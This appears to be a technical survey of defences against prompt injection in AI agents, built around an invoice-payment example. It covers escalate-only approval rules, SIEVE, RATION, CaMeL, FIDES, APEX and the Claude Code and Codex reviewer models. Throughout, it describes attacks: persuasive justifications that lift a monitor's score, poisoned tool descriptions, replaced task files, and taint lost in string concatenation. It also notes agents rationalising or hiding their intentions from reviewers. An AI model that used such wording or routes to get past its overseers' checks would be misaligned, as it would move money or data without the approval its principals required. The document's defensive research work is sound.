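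Code has to compute whether a payment needs approval from the call and the records. If a developer instead adds a "needs approval" field to the payment request and has the agent fill it in, the agent can choose the value as freely as it words its justification, and an overeager or mistaken agent may well choose false. The same applies to a risk level that an agent assigns to its own action.

Letting the agent ask for more scrutiny than the rules demand does no harm. An agent that is unsure about the new bank details can request an approver, and the escalate-only rule allows this. Codex's requests to leave the sandbox are also safe in this respect, because the sandbox continues to block the command if the agent doesn't ask.

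Tool servers raise the same problem, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat the servers' hints as untrusted by default. A later post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists four of these hints and the value a client should assume for each one the server omits.

| Hint | What the server states with it | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may change things |
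| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something | They may |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call has no further effect | Repeating may have further effects |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside parties | It does |

Every one of these defaults is the cautious value, so a tool whose server provides no hints gets the highest risk on all four, and any hint that differs from its default makes the tool look safer. If a company starts from the defaults and applies the escalate-only rule, hints from an untrusted server have no effect, because each one either repeats the default or would lower the requirement. They become useful only after the company has decided to trust the server. For a payment tool, the company might as well read the documentation once and write down its own values.

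### Conflicting rules, errors and timeouts

More than one rule can apply to the same payment. Under the company's rules, the amount calls for one approver and the bank change calls for two. A manager who is tired of approving routine bills might then add a third rule that lets payments to suppliers of more than five years' standing run automatically. If the software applies the first rule that matches, the outcome depends on the order of the rules, and a lenient rule at the top overrides the others whenever it matches. If the software applies the strictest matching rule, the payment still needs two approvers.

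When the strictest result applies, the order of the rules does not matter and a new rule cannot weaken the existing ones, so whoever adds it does not have to reread the whole file. This also removes an incentive to shape a request to match a lenient rule, since matching one more rule never makes the result more lenient. OpenAI's hooks for Codex work this way.

The drawback is that nobody can create an exception by adding a rule. If the company wants its payroll transfers to skip the two-approver check, somebody has to edit the strict rule and state the exception there, where whoever maintains it can see it. That is slower, which is probably right for a payment system. When no rule matches, the software should require an approver. Otherwise each new tool would run without approval until someone wrote a rule for it.

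Free text can also affect a decision through errors, which breaks non-interference even if no rule uses the text. For example, an overlong justification could crash the program that parses requests, in a pipeline that lets actions run when that program fails. Timeouts can have the same effect, since whoever controls the length or number of requests has some control over how long the checks take.

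Errors and timeouts must therefore leave the action blocked or send it to a person, as Codex does when its automatic reviewer fails. If the supplier database does not respond, the code has no date for the last change to the supplier's bank details. It must treat the missing date as a recent change, but a careless comparison could easily treat it as no change. If a human approver does not respond, the request should expire or pass to a deputy.

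This means a database outage also stops payments. The company can keep a manual process for urgent bills, in which two people check the details against paper records. It can also let the software retry, as long as the same rules apply to the second attempt.

### Risk-based access control before AI agents

The idea of granting permission according to measured risk comes from government secrecy. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, examined how the Defense Department controls access to classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel found the rules so rigid that some users avoided them. For example, the military treated drone imagery from Iraq as unclassified and protected it by improvised means.

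The panel proposed that officials first decide how much loss the country can tolerate, such as a certain number of secret documents a year, and then share information up to that limit. The limit has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The panel wanted "to maximize information flow" within the limit, whereas the existing system tried to minimise risk.

The panel also wanted to attach risk to the transaction, whereas the existing system labelled each document by the damage its disclosure could do. The panel pointed out that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing them a paper copy (The Washington Times, 2004). The invoice rules follow this reasoning. They require two approvers for a payment to the account entered three days ago, but not for a payment with the same payee and amount to the supplier's old account.

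JASON suggested tokens as a unit, with one token worth the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's on-screen access to one document. But it offered no way to compute the risk of anything else. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a study by IBM and the Defense Department, supplied a formula:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

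As a hypothetical example, if 0.1% of payments to long-standing accounts are fraudulent, paying the 4,800-euro invoice to such an account carries an expected loss of 4.80 euros. If 5% of payments to recently changed accounts are fraudulent, the expected loss on the same payment is 240 euros.

Cheng and colleagues divided the risk scale into bands. The system allows access below a "soft boundary", denies it above a "hard boundary", and in between allows it with precautions, such as closer auditing. The approval requirement is structured the same way, with human approval as the precaution in the middle. Each user also gets a risk budget, from which the system subtracts the part of each access's risk above the soft boundary. This limits how much risk a user can accumulate through many moderately risky accesses.

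They acknowledge that the probability is a guess, and argue that every access policy is a guess about the future whether or not it contains a number. That seems right, but it makes the source of the guess more important. In the invoice example, the 5% depends on a date in the supplier record. If a requester could lower that probability to 0.1% by writing a reassuring sentence, the measured risk would fall by a factor of 50 without any change to the payment.

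### SIEVE: a score that includes the justification

SIEVE is a carefully designed defense against indirect prompt injection that gives the text some weight. It has two stages and uses the justification only in the second.

Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the user's request and the formal descriptions of the tools into a plan that lists the expected tool calls and where each argument should come from. If the user asks the agent to pay 4,800 euros to the account on file, the plan fixes the amount at 4,800 and ties the account number to a field of the supplier record. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the plan. If everything matches, the call runs immediately.

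The justification cannot change the result of this comparison, but the comparison only establishes that the payment is the one the user asked for. It would let the 4,800 euros go to the account entered three days ago, because that is now the account on file. The company's two-approver rule would also have to be applied.

The second stage handles calls that depart from the plan and calls that the code cannot check, for example because the account number appears only in the wording of the invoice. It computes a score:

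score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × causal contribution + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the user's request and the agent's justification, rescaled from 0 to 1. Causal contribution is a language model's judgement of how necessary the action is for the user's task. Source is a reliability grade for the place the information came from, and risk is the fixed value for the tool. SIEVE blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or less, approves it if the score is 0.8 or more, and asks the user in between.

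The adjudicator, the model that judges causal contribution, also receives the justification. The agent's wording can therefore affect two terms that together carry 80% of the weight. The following inputs are hypothetical, except for the risk of 0.9, which is SIEVE's value for scheduling a bank transaction.

| | Plain justification | Persuasive justification |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
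| Causal contribution | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Source | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.06 + 0.42 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.54 | 0.09 + 0.665 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.815 |
| Outcome | Ask the user | Approve |

SIEVE assigns a value of 1.0 to sending money immediately. With that value, the scores are 0.53 and 0.805, and the outcomes stay the same. The payment is identical in both columns. If better wording accounts for the difference, it has removed the only human check, which both non-interference and the escalate-only rule forbid.

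Most of the change in the score comes through the adjudicator. The rise in relevance adds 0.03, and the rise in causal contribution adds 0.245. The tool's risk has little effect by comparison, since the gap between reading a file (0.1) and sending money (1.0) changes the score by only 0.09. A strong enough account of why the payment is necessary can therefore outweigh the fact that it is a payment. Any score that adds its components together allows this unless it also sets a floor.

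Liang and colleagues built in several safeguards. They give relevance a small weight because they do not treat it as sufficient evidence of authorisation. They instruct the adjudicator that only the user's request has authority, and that files, emails and tool results may supply facts but cannot authorise anything. Outside text cannot edit the plan directly, because the software adds a new step only after the adjudicator approves it or the user confirms it. The software also records every component of the score, so an auditor can later see which one took an action over the threshold. The threshold for consequential tools is high. The adjudicator marks actions from 1 to 10, and if the software divides the mark by ten, a 9 would leave the payment in the table at 0.79 or below, so the user would still have to confirm it.

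On AgentLure, a benchmark in which injected text is disguised as evidence for the task, SIEVE cut the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94% (19 of 320 attacks). The agent still completed 97.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 12% to 0.34%. IPIGuard, a stricter defense, let only 2.81% of the AgentLure attacks succeed, but the agent completed just 42.5% of the ordinary tasks. A language model played the user whenever SIEVE asked for confirmation, so the figures do not account for mistakes a busy person might make.

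Liang and colleagues also gave a model the full scoring policy and the threshold, and had it reword each attack without changing the target action. Successes rose from 19 to 24 (7.5%). The new wording may have worked on the agent, the adjudicator or both, so the increase doesn't measure the score's weakness alone. The model also reworded each attack only once, whereas a real attacker could revise an attack after seeing it fail.

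They tested the ingredients by removing one at a time, on AgentDojo with a different model. Removing causal contribution raised the attack success rate from 0.53% to 4.95%, and removing any of the others raised it too. The increase from removing relevance doesn't show that the justification should be scored, because the test removed only the similarity calculation, gave its weight to the other terms, and still showed the adjudicator the justification. An experiment that also withheld the justification from the adjudicator would settle the question.

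The 19 original failures all had the same cause, and a better formula would not have prevented them. In each, the user told the agent to follow a task written down elsewhere, such as the action item in a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced that task entirely. In the paper's example, the altered event asked the agent to share a budget file with an outsider, and the adjudicator approved it. The record of the run contained nothing to distinguish the genuine instruction from the false one. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs authenticated outside evidence. For the invoice, that could be a call to the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the bank details changed.

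### RATION: counting instead of weighing

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) apply JASON's idea to AI agents but omit the justification. They argue that risk-based control never spread widely because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear the consequences of misuse. Agents act quickly and without that fear, and they can do damage through a long series of individually permitted steps. RATION therefore keeps running totals and never combines them into one score, so a good value in one cannot offset a bad value in another.

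Its policy for each task has two parts. The first consists of explicit limits from the user's request. If the user says "pay this supplier, no more than 5,000 euros, in one payment", the policy contains a permitted payee, a maximum amount per call and a maximum number of calls. A language model called the Provisioner extracts these limits before the agent starts.

The second part comes from past runs without attacks. A model sorts earlier requests into categories such as "payments" or "account review". For each category, the software lists the tools used in those runs and records the number of tool calls, the number of calls that changed data or contacted an outside party, and the number of tokens used. It then sets a threshold for each of these three quantities at the 95th percentile, which is the 95th value when 100 past payment tasks are ranked from lowest to highest, or the highest value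 when there are fewer than 20 tasks.

While the agent works, a deterministic monitor, ordinary code with no model in it, checks every call against the policy. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list. The thresholds are softer because about one normal task in 20 exceeds each of them. When a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so a threshold of 8 calls becomes 12 and later 18. An agent that persists in making the call will get through unless it reaches an explicit limit, which stays fixed. Du and colleagues chose this design for fully automatic tests and expect an interactive product to ask the user instead.

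The hardest test of RATION was DTap, a benchmark that covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks developed by another AI agent. RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. A defence that simply restricted the available tools cut the attack success rate further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

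At an attack success rate of 16.5%, about one attack in six still succeeds, and the improvement varied by domain. The rate fell from 40.6% to 4% in customer service and from 32.8% to 10.3% in finance, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine, perhaps because an agent can produce a harmful diagnosis or treatment plan without making an unusual number of calls or using a forbidden tool.

The simplest controls accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. In DTap's telecom tasks, explicit limits alone cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%, and adding the list of permitted tools cut it to 6.4%. Adding the 95th-percentile thresholds made no further difference in those tasks, but on another benchmark, AgentDyn, they reduced the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%. The invoice rules are also simple controls, since they limit the amount and the payee.

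RATION still relies on models to define the task categories, label each tool by whether it can change anything, choose the category for a new request and extract the explicit limits. If the Provisioner fails to extract "no more than 5,000 euros", the monitor will allow a larger payment even though it enforces every other restriction correctly. Du and colleagues manually checked the category chosen for each of 100 tasks and found it consistent with the request every time.

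It handles errors less well. If the Provisioner's list of limits is invalid twice in a row, the task runs without explicit limits, even though explicit limits gave most of the protection in the telecom tests. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category. Stopping to ask would be safer for a payment agent.

Outside text has little chance to exploit these gaps, because the Provisioner finishes before the agent reads any emails or web pages. The Provisioner does read the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its text over up to 200 runs per task, the success rate in the telecom tasks reached 15.7%, and every success relied on an altered tool description. In one case, a false billing rule in a description led the agent to report a bill of $75.89 as $80. The monitor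 detected nothing wrong because the agent had called the right tool with the right customer number. When the software restored the descriptions from a trusted copy before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%, even after the attacker had adapted to that change.

A company could enforce its invoice rules with this kind of monitor. The user's request would not mention the recent bank change, so the Provisioner could not extract a related limit from the request, and a single payment of 4,800 euros would look normal by every measure. The company would have to write its own rule about recent bank changes and have trusted code supply the date of the change.

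## What if the decision depends on what the text says?

The invoice rules can leave out the justification because the tool call and the supplier record contain everything they need. Other requests are harder to judge without the accompanying text. A refund claim without the complaint is only a name and an amount. When an engineer asks for emergency access to a locked database, the only reason to grant it is her claim that something has broken. The 4,800-euro invoice might also come with a letter saying that it replaces last month's invoice, which had the wrong tax number. A pipeline that drops the letter cannot tell whether the invoice is a replacement or a second bill. Two people approved the earlier invoice, so if the letter is true, two more approvals would repeat their work.

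How often a decision depends on such content varies by type of task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by whether one fixed sequence of tool calls would solve the task whatever the data contained. No such sequence existed for 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of messaging tasks, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

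A decision that seems to depend on text can sometimes be made without it. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues expected their defence to block this, because outsiders write the transaction descriptions. The agent sometimes completed the task anyway by judging the amounts without opening any descriptions. A company should check whether typed fields, such as amounts, are enough to make a decision before it builds anything more elaborate.

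### Quarantined extraction

When the text does matter, a company can reduce it to a few typed values before anything with authority sees it. This is quarantined extraction, and for the supplier's letter it takes four steps:

1. The company writes a question and a fixed list of answers. Here the question is why the supplier sent the invoice, and the answers are "new purchase", "deposit", "correction" and "other".
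2. A language model without tools reads the letter and returns one answer. It cannot pay anyone, send messages or see other requests.
3. Ordinary code compares the answer with the list. If it finds anything else, even a permitted answer with a sentence attached, it records "other".
4. The approval rule reads that value and the typed fields of the payment. Neither the rule nor any model with tools sees the letter.

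If the letter contains an instruction to approve the payment, the reader model may well follow it, but the code records "other" because "approve" is not on the list. An instruction could still make the model return "correction", but the supplier could get the same answer just by writing that the invoice is a correction.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. Malicious text in a file can get it counted as an invoice, but whoever controls the file could also have put a real invoice in it. Extraction thus limits an outsider to lying. They can no longer use the letter to introduce a new action or account number, but they can still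 give a false reason in it.

### The lowest requirement on the list

Suppose the company decides that a correction needs only one approver, because two people have already approved the original. The requirements for the 4,800-euro payment are then as follows.

| Answer from the letter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New purchase | Two approvers |
| Deposit | Two approvers |
| Other | Two approvers |
| Correction | One approver |

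The reader model can work perfectly and still return "correction", because that is what the letter claims. Anyone who can write a letter can therefore get the payment through with one approver. If V is the list of permitted answers, and R(x, c, v) is the requirement for payment x in verified context c when the answer is v, then

real requirement = the minimum of R(x, c, v) over all v in V

Here the minimum is one approver, and the two-approver rule applies only to suppliers who don't claim a correction. The company can work this out from the table without testing any model. If it would accept one approver for every payment of this kind, it doesn't need the reason codes. Otherwise, it has to apply the escalate-only rule to the codes too, so that no code can lower the requirement by itself. A code can still send the request to the clerk who handled the original invoice.

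A more resistant reader model would not help. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that a decision should depend only on the task-relevant parts of the text, so flattery and a confident tone would have no influence. But the reader model has to find out whether the invoice is a correction, so a false statement about that is relevant to the task, and even an ideal reader would report it faithfully.

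Some designs rely on short lists because they let through little information. Costa and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a policy might accept it even for a consequential action. With n possible answers, an outsider controls at most log₂ n bits, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also notes. The four reason codes carry two bits, far too few to encode an account number. But one bit is enough to remove an approver, so the harm depends on what the rule does with each answer rather than on the length of the list.

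A value can have the right format even if its source has no authority to set it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) tested 192 attempts to control an agent's action through outside content. Unauthorised actions ran in every case when the software required only a fixed output format. None ran when it also checked that each value's source had authority over that field, and the harmless actions still went through. Requiring a format also does little to improve a model's judgement. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ordering agents and found that a strict format reduced the rate at which Gemma-2-2B accepted unsafe orders only from 45% to 41.7%, while gpt-oss-120b accepted almost none with or without it.

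### Let the record decide

The remedy is to let the text point to a record and let the record decide. The reader model extracts a reference number from the letter along with the reason code. Code then looks up the number in the purchasing system and lowers the requirement only if the record passes four checks:

- The payee in the record is the payee in the proposed payment, by fixed identifier and not by name.
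- The amount is the same.
- Someone other than the requester created the record, under their own login.
- No earlier payment has used the record.

A genuine record can still be the wrong one, because the requester chooses which record to cite. A company with thousands of past invoices has a genuine approval for almost any sum. If the code checked only that invoice 2231 existed and had two approvals, a fraudulent supplier could cite another supplier's invoice, and a dishonest clerk could cite an old one that the company has already paid. Checking that the payee matches rules out the other supplier's invoice, and checking that the amount matches stops an approval for 300 euros from being used for a payment of 4,800. The authorship check stops requesters from citing records they created themselves.

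With all four checks in place, the requester can choose only among records that already support this payment. The requirement can be lowered only if such a record exists, and the reduction is then justified no matter who pointed the record out. The code could even search for a matching record without using the letter, and the decision would again satisfy non-interference. The reference number in the letter saves the code that search, and if the number is wrong, the only consequence is that the payment still needs two approvers.

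The record must also address the reason for the stricter requirement. Last month's invoice can show that the company owes 4,800 euros, but the stricter rule concerns the bank change, and the invoice lists the old account, so it can't show where the money should go now. To relax the rule, the company would need a record of the new account, such as an employee's note that the supplier confirmed it on the old phone number. Without one, this payment needs two approvers even if the letter is true.

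The other two requests work the same way. The engineer's request can refer to an open incident, and code can check that the incident concerns the same database and that the monitoring system opened it, not the engineer. A claim that a parcel never arrived can be checked against the carrier's delivery record.

Some true claims have no record to confirm them, such as a customer's claim that a cup was cracked when she unwrapped it. By the lowest-requirement argument, a shop that refunds up to 20 euros on a customer's word will refund that much to anyone who asks. This may be a sensible way to avoid disputes, especially with a yearly limit per customer. Few companies would grant access to a production database on the same terms, so when no incident record matches the request, a person has to decide.

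### Designs for whole agents

An agent that reads a mailbox, consults three systems and then makes a payment reads untrusted text at many points, so researchers have proposed ways to build the same separation into the whole agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that differ in how much influence they allow outside text.

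| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | The result for that document |
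| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only through variable names | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first action, but not the wording of the reply |

Most of these patterns build the check into the agent's structure, through the order of the steps or through which model receives which data, and don't track individual values. As a result, the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks. How many tasks it can no longer do depends on the implementation, and other groups have measured this for more complete systems.

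#### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model, which has tools and reads only trusted input, and a quarantined model, which has no tools and reads everything else. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the privileged model needs a summary of the supplier's letter, the controller has the quarantined model write one, stores it as a variable, say $VAR2, and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then have the controller display $VAR2 to the user without reading it. Willison allowed one exception, which is the quarantined extraction described above. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller may pass the category to the privileged model after checking that it is on the list.

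The controller tracks which variables hold outside text, and the check sits between the two models. As long as the controller has no bugs, the design guarantees that this text never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the actions, but the values in the variables can still be wrong. If the privileged model plans to pay "the account number in the letter", the quarantined model will supply whatever number the letter contains, and the money will go to that account.

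Willison published no measurements and called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because of its complexity. Costa and colleagues later tested a stripped-down version, in which the agent could pass variables but had no quarantined model to read them. With GPT-4o, it completed between 38% and 57% of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments, compared with 70% to 99% for an ordinary agent.

#### CaMeL

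Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix the problem of the wrong account number. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a policy. If the account number in a payment came from the letter, the policy can block the payment or send it to a person, even though the payment was in the plan.

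According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a branch. This is the lowest-requirement argument applied to a whole program, since an outsider who controls the data can steer the agent into the worst branch the data can reach. In an extreme case that Garby and colleagues came across, the privileged model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions, and it wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With the policies switched off, the file's contents could then trigger a call to any tool, and the attack succeeded in two test runs.

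The guarantee also depends on values keeping their tags. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's interpreter inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, the result counted as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem between agents. When one CaMeL agent includes text from a database in a request to another, the second agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction. In their demonstration, the second agent therefore emailed job applicants' data to an outsider, although each agent was following its own program. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channels.

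Estimates of how many tasks agents complete with CaMeL vary widely. In the banking part of AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues measured 67% to 71% of harmless tasks completed with CaMeL's policies off and 37.5% with them on. On the full benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *APEX*, discussed below, reports 76.3% of tasks completed and a 1.1% attack success rate. All three evaluations come from developers of competing systems, who used different models and settings, so the results don't support a single figure. Garby and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it changes only the policies. CaMeL's users also have to write and maintain those policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden.

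#### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to data instead of having the model write a program. One label records whether a value is trusted, and another records who may read it. When two values are combined, the result gets the more restrictive label, so a sentence that draws on the supplier record and the letter counts as untrusted. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The agent can have a quarantined model query the variable, or it can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted.

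The check runs directly before each tool call. For a payment, a policy can require both the decision to pay and every argument to come from trusted data. The guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

With the policies on, Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic grading counted three successes, which they examined and rejected. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

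| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and the model struggled with variables. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better, but a better model still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking failures were of this kind, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

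FIDES can also include a value's type in its label, so a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text. Costa and colleagues didn't test this option, so the absence of successful attacks in their tests doesn't show that it is safe.

### Endorsement

Under the strictest labels, nothing in the supplier's letter could affect a payment. But the record check lets the letter's reference number affect it, so the pipeline needs an exception. This exception is called endorsement, an explicit step that lets low-trust data affect a high-trust decision. Because the step is explicit, an auditor can find every place it happens and ask what justifies it.

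*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives a test for a sound endorsement. The value may determine whether it matches an expectation, but it must not influence the expectation or the comparison procedure. An attacker can then make the check fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted. The record check meets this test because the payee and the amount come from the payment and the purchasing system, and the letter cannot change either. Asking a second language model whether the reference looks right fails the test, because an attacker can write text that persuades that model to accept it. A person can also endorse a value. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted data can reach a sensitive action only after the user has confirmed the exact value, and the confirmation applies only to that value and one tool.

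Garby and colleagues tested how much endorsement helps their agent, Randori, which writes its endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. Without endorsement, the share of harmless banking tasks it completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. SIEVE's 19 failures, described in the previous section, were of the same kind. Labels can't help in these cases because the user has endorsed the file that contains the false information.

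#### APEX

*APEX* (October 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and eight other institutions, relies on narrow endorsements. A model turns the user's request into an authorisation contract before the agent reads any untrusted content. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each argument's value may come from, but doesn't fix the values themselves.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's corrected invoice to the account on file. The contract would permit one payment, with the amount taken from the invoice and the account number from the supplier record. The invoice is endorsed only as a source for the amount. If it also mentions a new account, the agent may read that, but the contract would not permit a payment to that account.

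Two checks enforce this when the agent proposes the payment. The first traces each argument back to the source named in the contract and rejects the payment if it cannot reproduce the proposed value from what that source returned. The second uses unique markers to replace selected pieces of untrusted content that the contract does not allow to reach the payment. If a marker turns up in the proposed call, the agent has used information that the user never endorsed. After a rejection, APEX tries to rebuild the call from approved values, or gives the remaining task to a fresh agent that has not seen the suspect text.

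In the developers' own tests, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. The defence slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo, from 88.7% to 86.6%. On another benchmark, ASB-OPI, it cut the attack success rate from 59.8% to 0%, and the rate stayed at 0% on three sets of attacks that an automated attacker had refined. One of these sets raised the attack success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%.

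On ASB-OPI, removing the check against the contract raised the attack success rate to 57.6%, while removing the markers made no difference. On MCPTox, which tests attacks through tool descriptions, removing the markers raised the rate from 0% to 6.45%. Independent groups have not yet had much time to attack the system.

APEX's protection is limited by its contract. If the contract takes the amount from the invoice, an inflated amount will pass, so the company still needs to check the amount against the order. If several values satisfy the contract, as when the supplier has two open invoices, a model chooses between them, and the contract doesn't prevent it from choosing the worst one. A vague request may also produce a contract that blocks legitimate work.

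Some requests cannot be turned into a useful contract. The developers give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email, which lets whoever wrote the email choose the actions. They suggest setting limits in advance on who may supply such instructions and which actions they may authorise, and asking the user whenever those limits have to change. A clerk who tells the invoice agent to do whatever the supplier's letter asks would first have to name the permitted actions, which should not include changing the bank account.

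## Should a model that reviews actions see the agent's explanation?

APEX's contract works when a model can list the permitted actions before the agent starts. A coding agent may need any of thousands of shell commands, and nobody can foresee many of them. Claude Code and Codex therefore leave part of the decision to a reviewer model that judges commands as they come up, but their developers disagree about what this model should read. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and little else. In Codex's Auto-review, it also sees the agent's messages to the user and the tools' output.

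With auto mode's inputs, a reviewer of the 4,800-euro payment would see the clerk's request and the call, with its payee, amount and account number. It would not see the justification or the supplier's email, so the sentence about the finance director could not affect its decision. With Auto-review's inputs, it would see both, along with an instruction to treat them as evidence that may be false.

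Many models also generate hidden reasoning before they act. Both products withhold this reasoning from the reviewer, so the disagreement is only about the visible explanation and the tool results. A separate monitor can still read the hidden reasoning. Anthropic notes that an agent may conceal its intentions when it reasons but reveal them when it acts, or the reverse, so checking the reasoning and checking the actions catch different failures.

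### Auto mode

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. In this mode, ordinary code settles many calls before they reach a model. Users and organisations can write deny rules, which block a call in every mode, and ask rules, which always prompt the user. Anthropic also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting a critical folder. Claude Code then allows the first two tiers, which are read-only tools and edits inside the project, since a person can check the edits later in the version history. The third tier, which includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and launching further agents, goes to the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

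Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without review, and a broad rule can make the classifier pointless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that begins with "python". Claude Code suspends broad rules while auto mode is on and keeps narrower ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. A narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through, so users can choose to send nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

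The classifier applies more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, all written in ordinary prose. Some blocks are absolute, such as the one against sending a company's secrets to an outsider, even at the user's request. But a model has to interpret these rules, so even the absolute ones are weaker than they would be in code. Anthropic's configuration guide therefore recommends deny rules outside the classifier for anything that must never run. The guide also warns that an exception added by one developer can override an organisation's softer block rules. For the invoice, the two-approver rule would belong in the code that runs before the classifier.

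#### What the classifier reads

The software removes the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls and everything the tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's words because an agent can produce persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, and a classifier that reads them may treat them as true. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually enters through them, and a classifier cannot follow an instruction on a web page it never sees.

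Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs this material. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The classifier can block the call without seeing the file, because the user never asked the agent to send the passwords off the computer.

The main agent still has to read tool results to do its work, so a separate probe scans them first. When a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. An injection then has to get past the probe, steer the agent and produce a call that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request. As a hypothetical example, if the probe missed one attack in five, the agent acted on one in ten of those, and the classifier allowed one in ten of the resulting calls, one attack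 in 500 would succeed.

That multiplication assumes the layers fail independently. Hiding the text from the classifier helps, because wording that gets past the probe doesn't directly affect the classifier. The layers may still fail together when a harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account, looks like the requested one.

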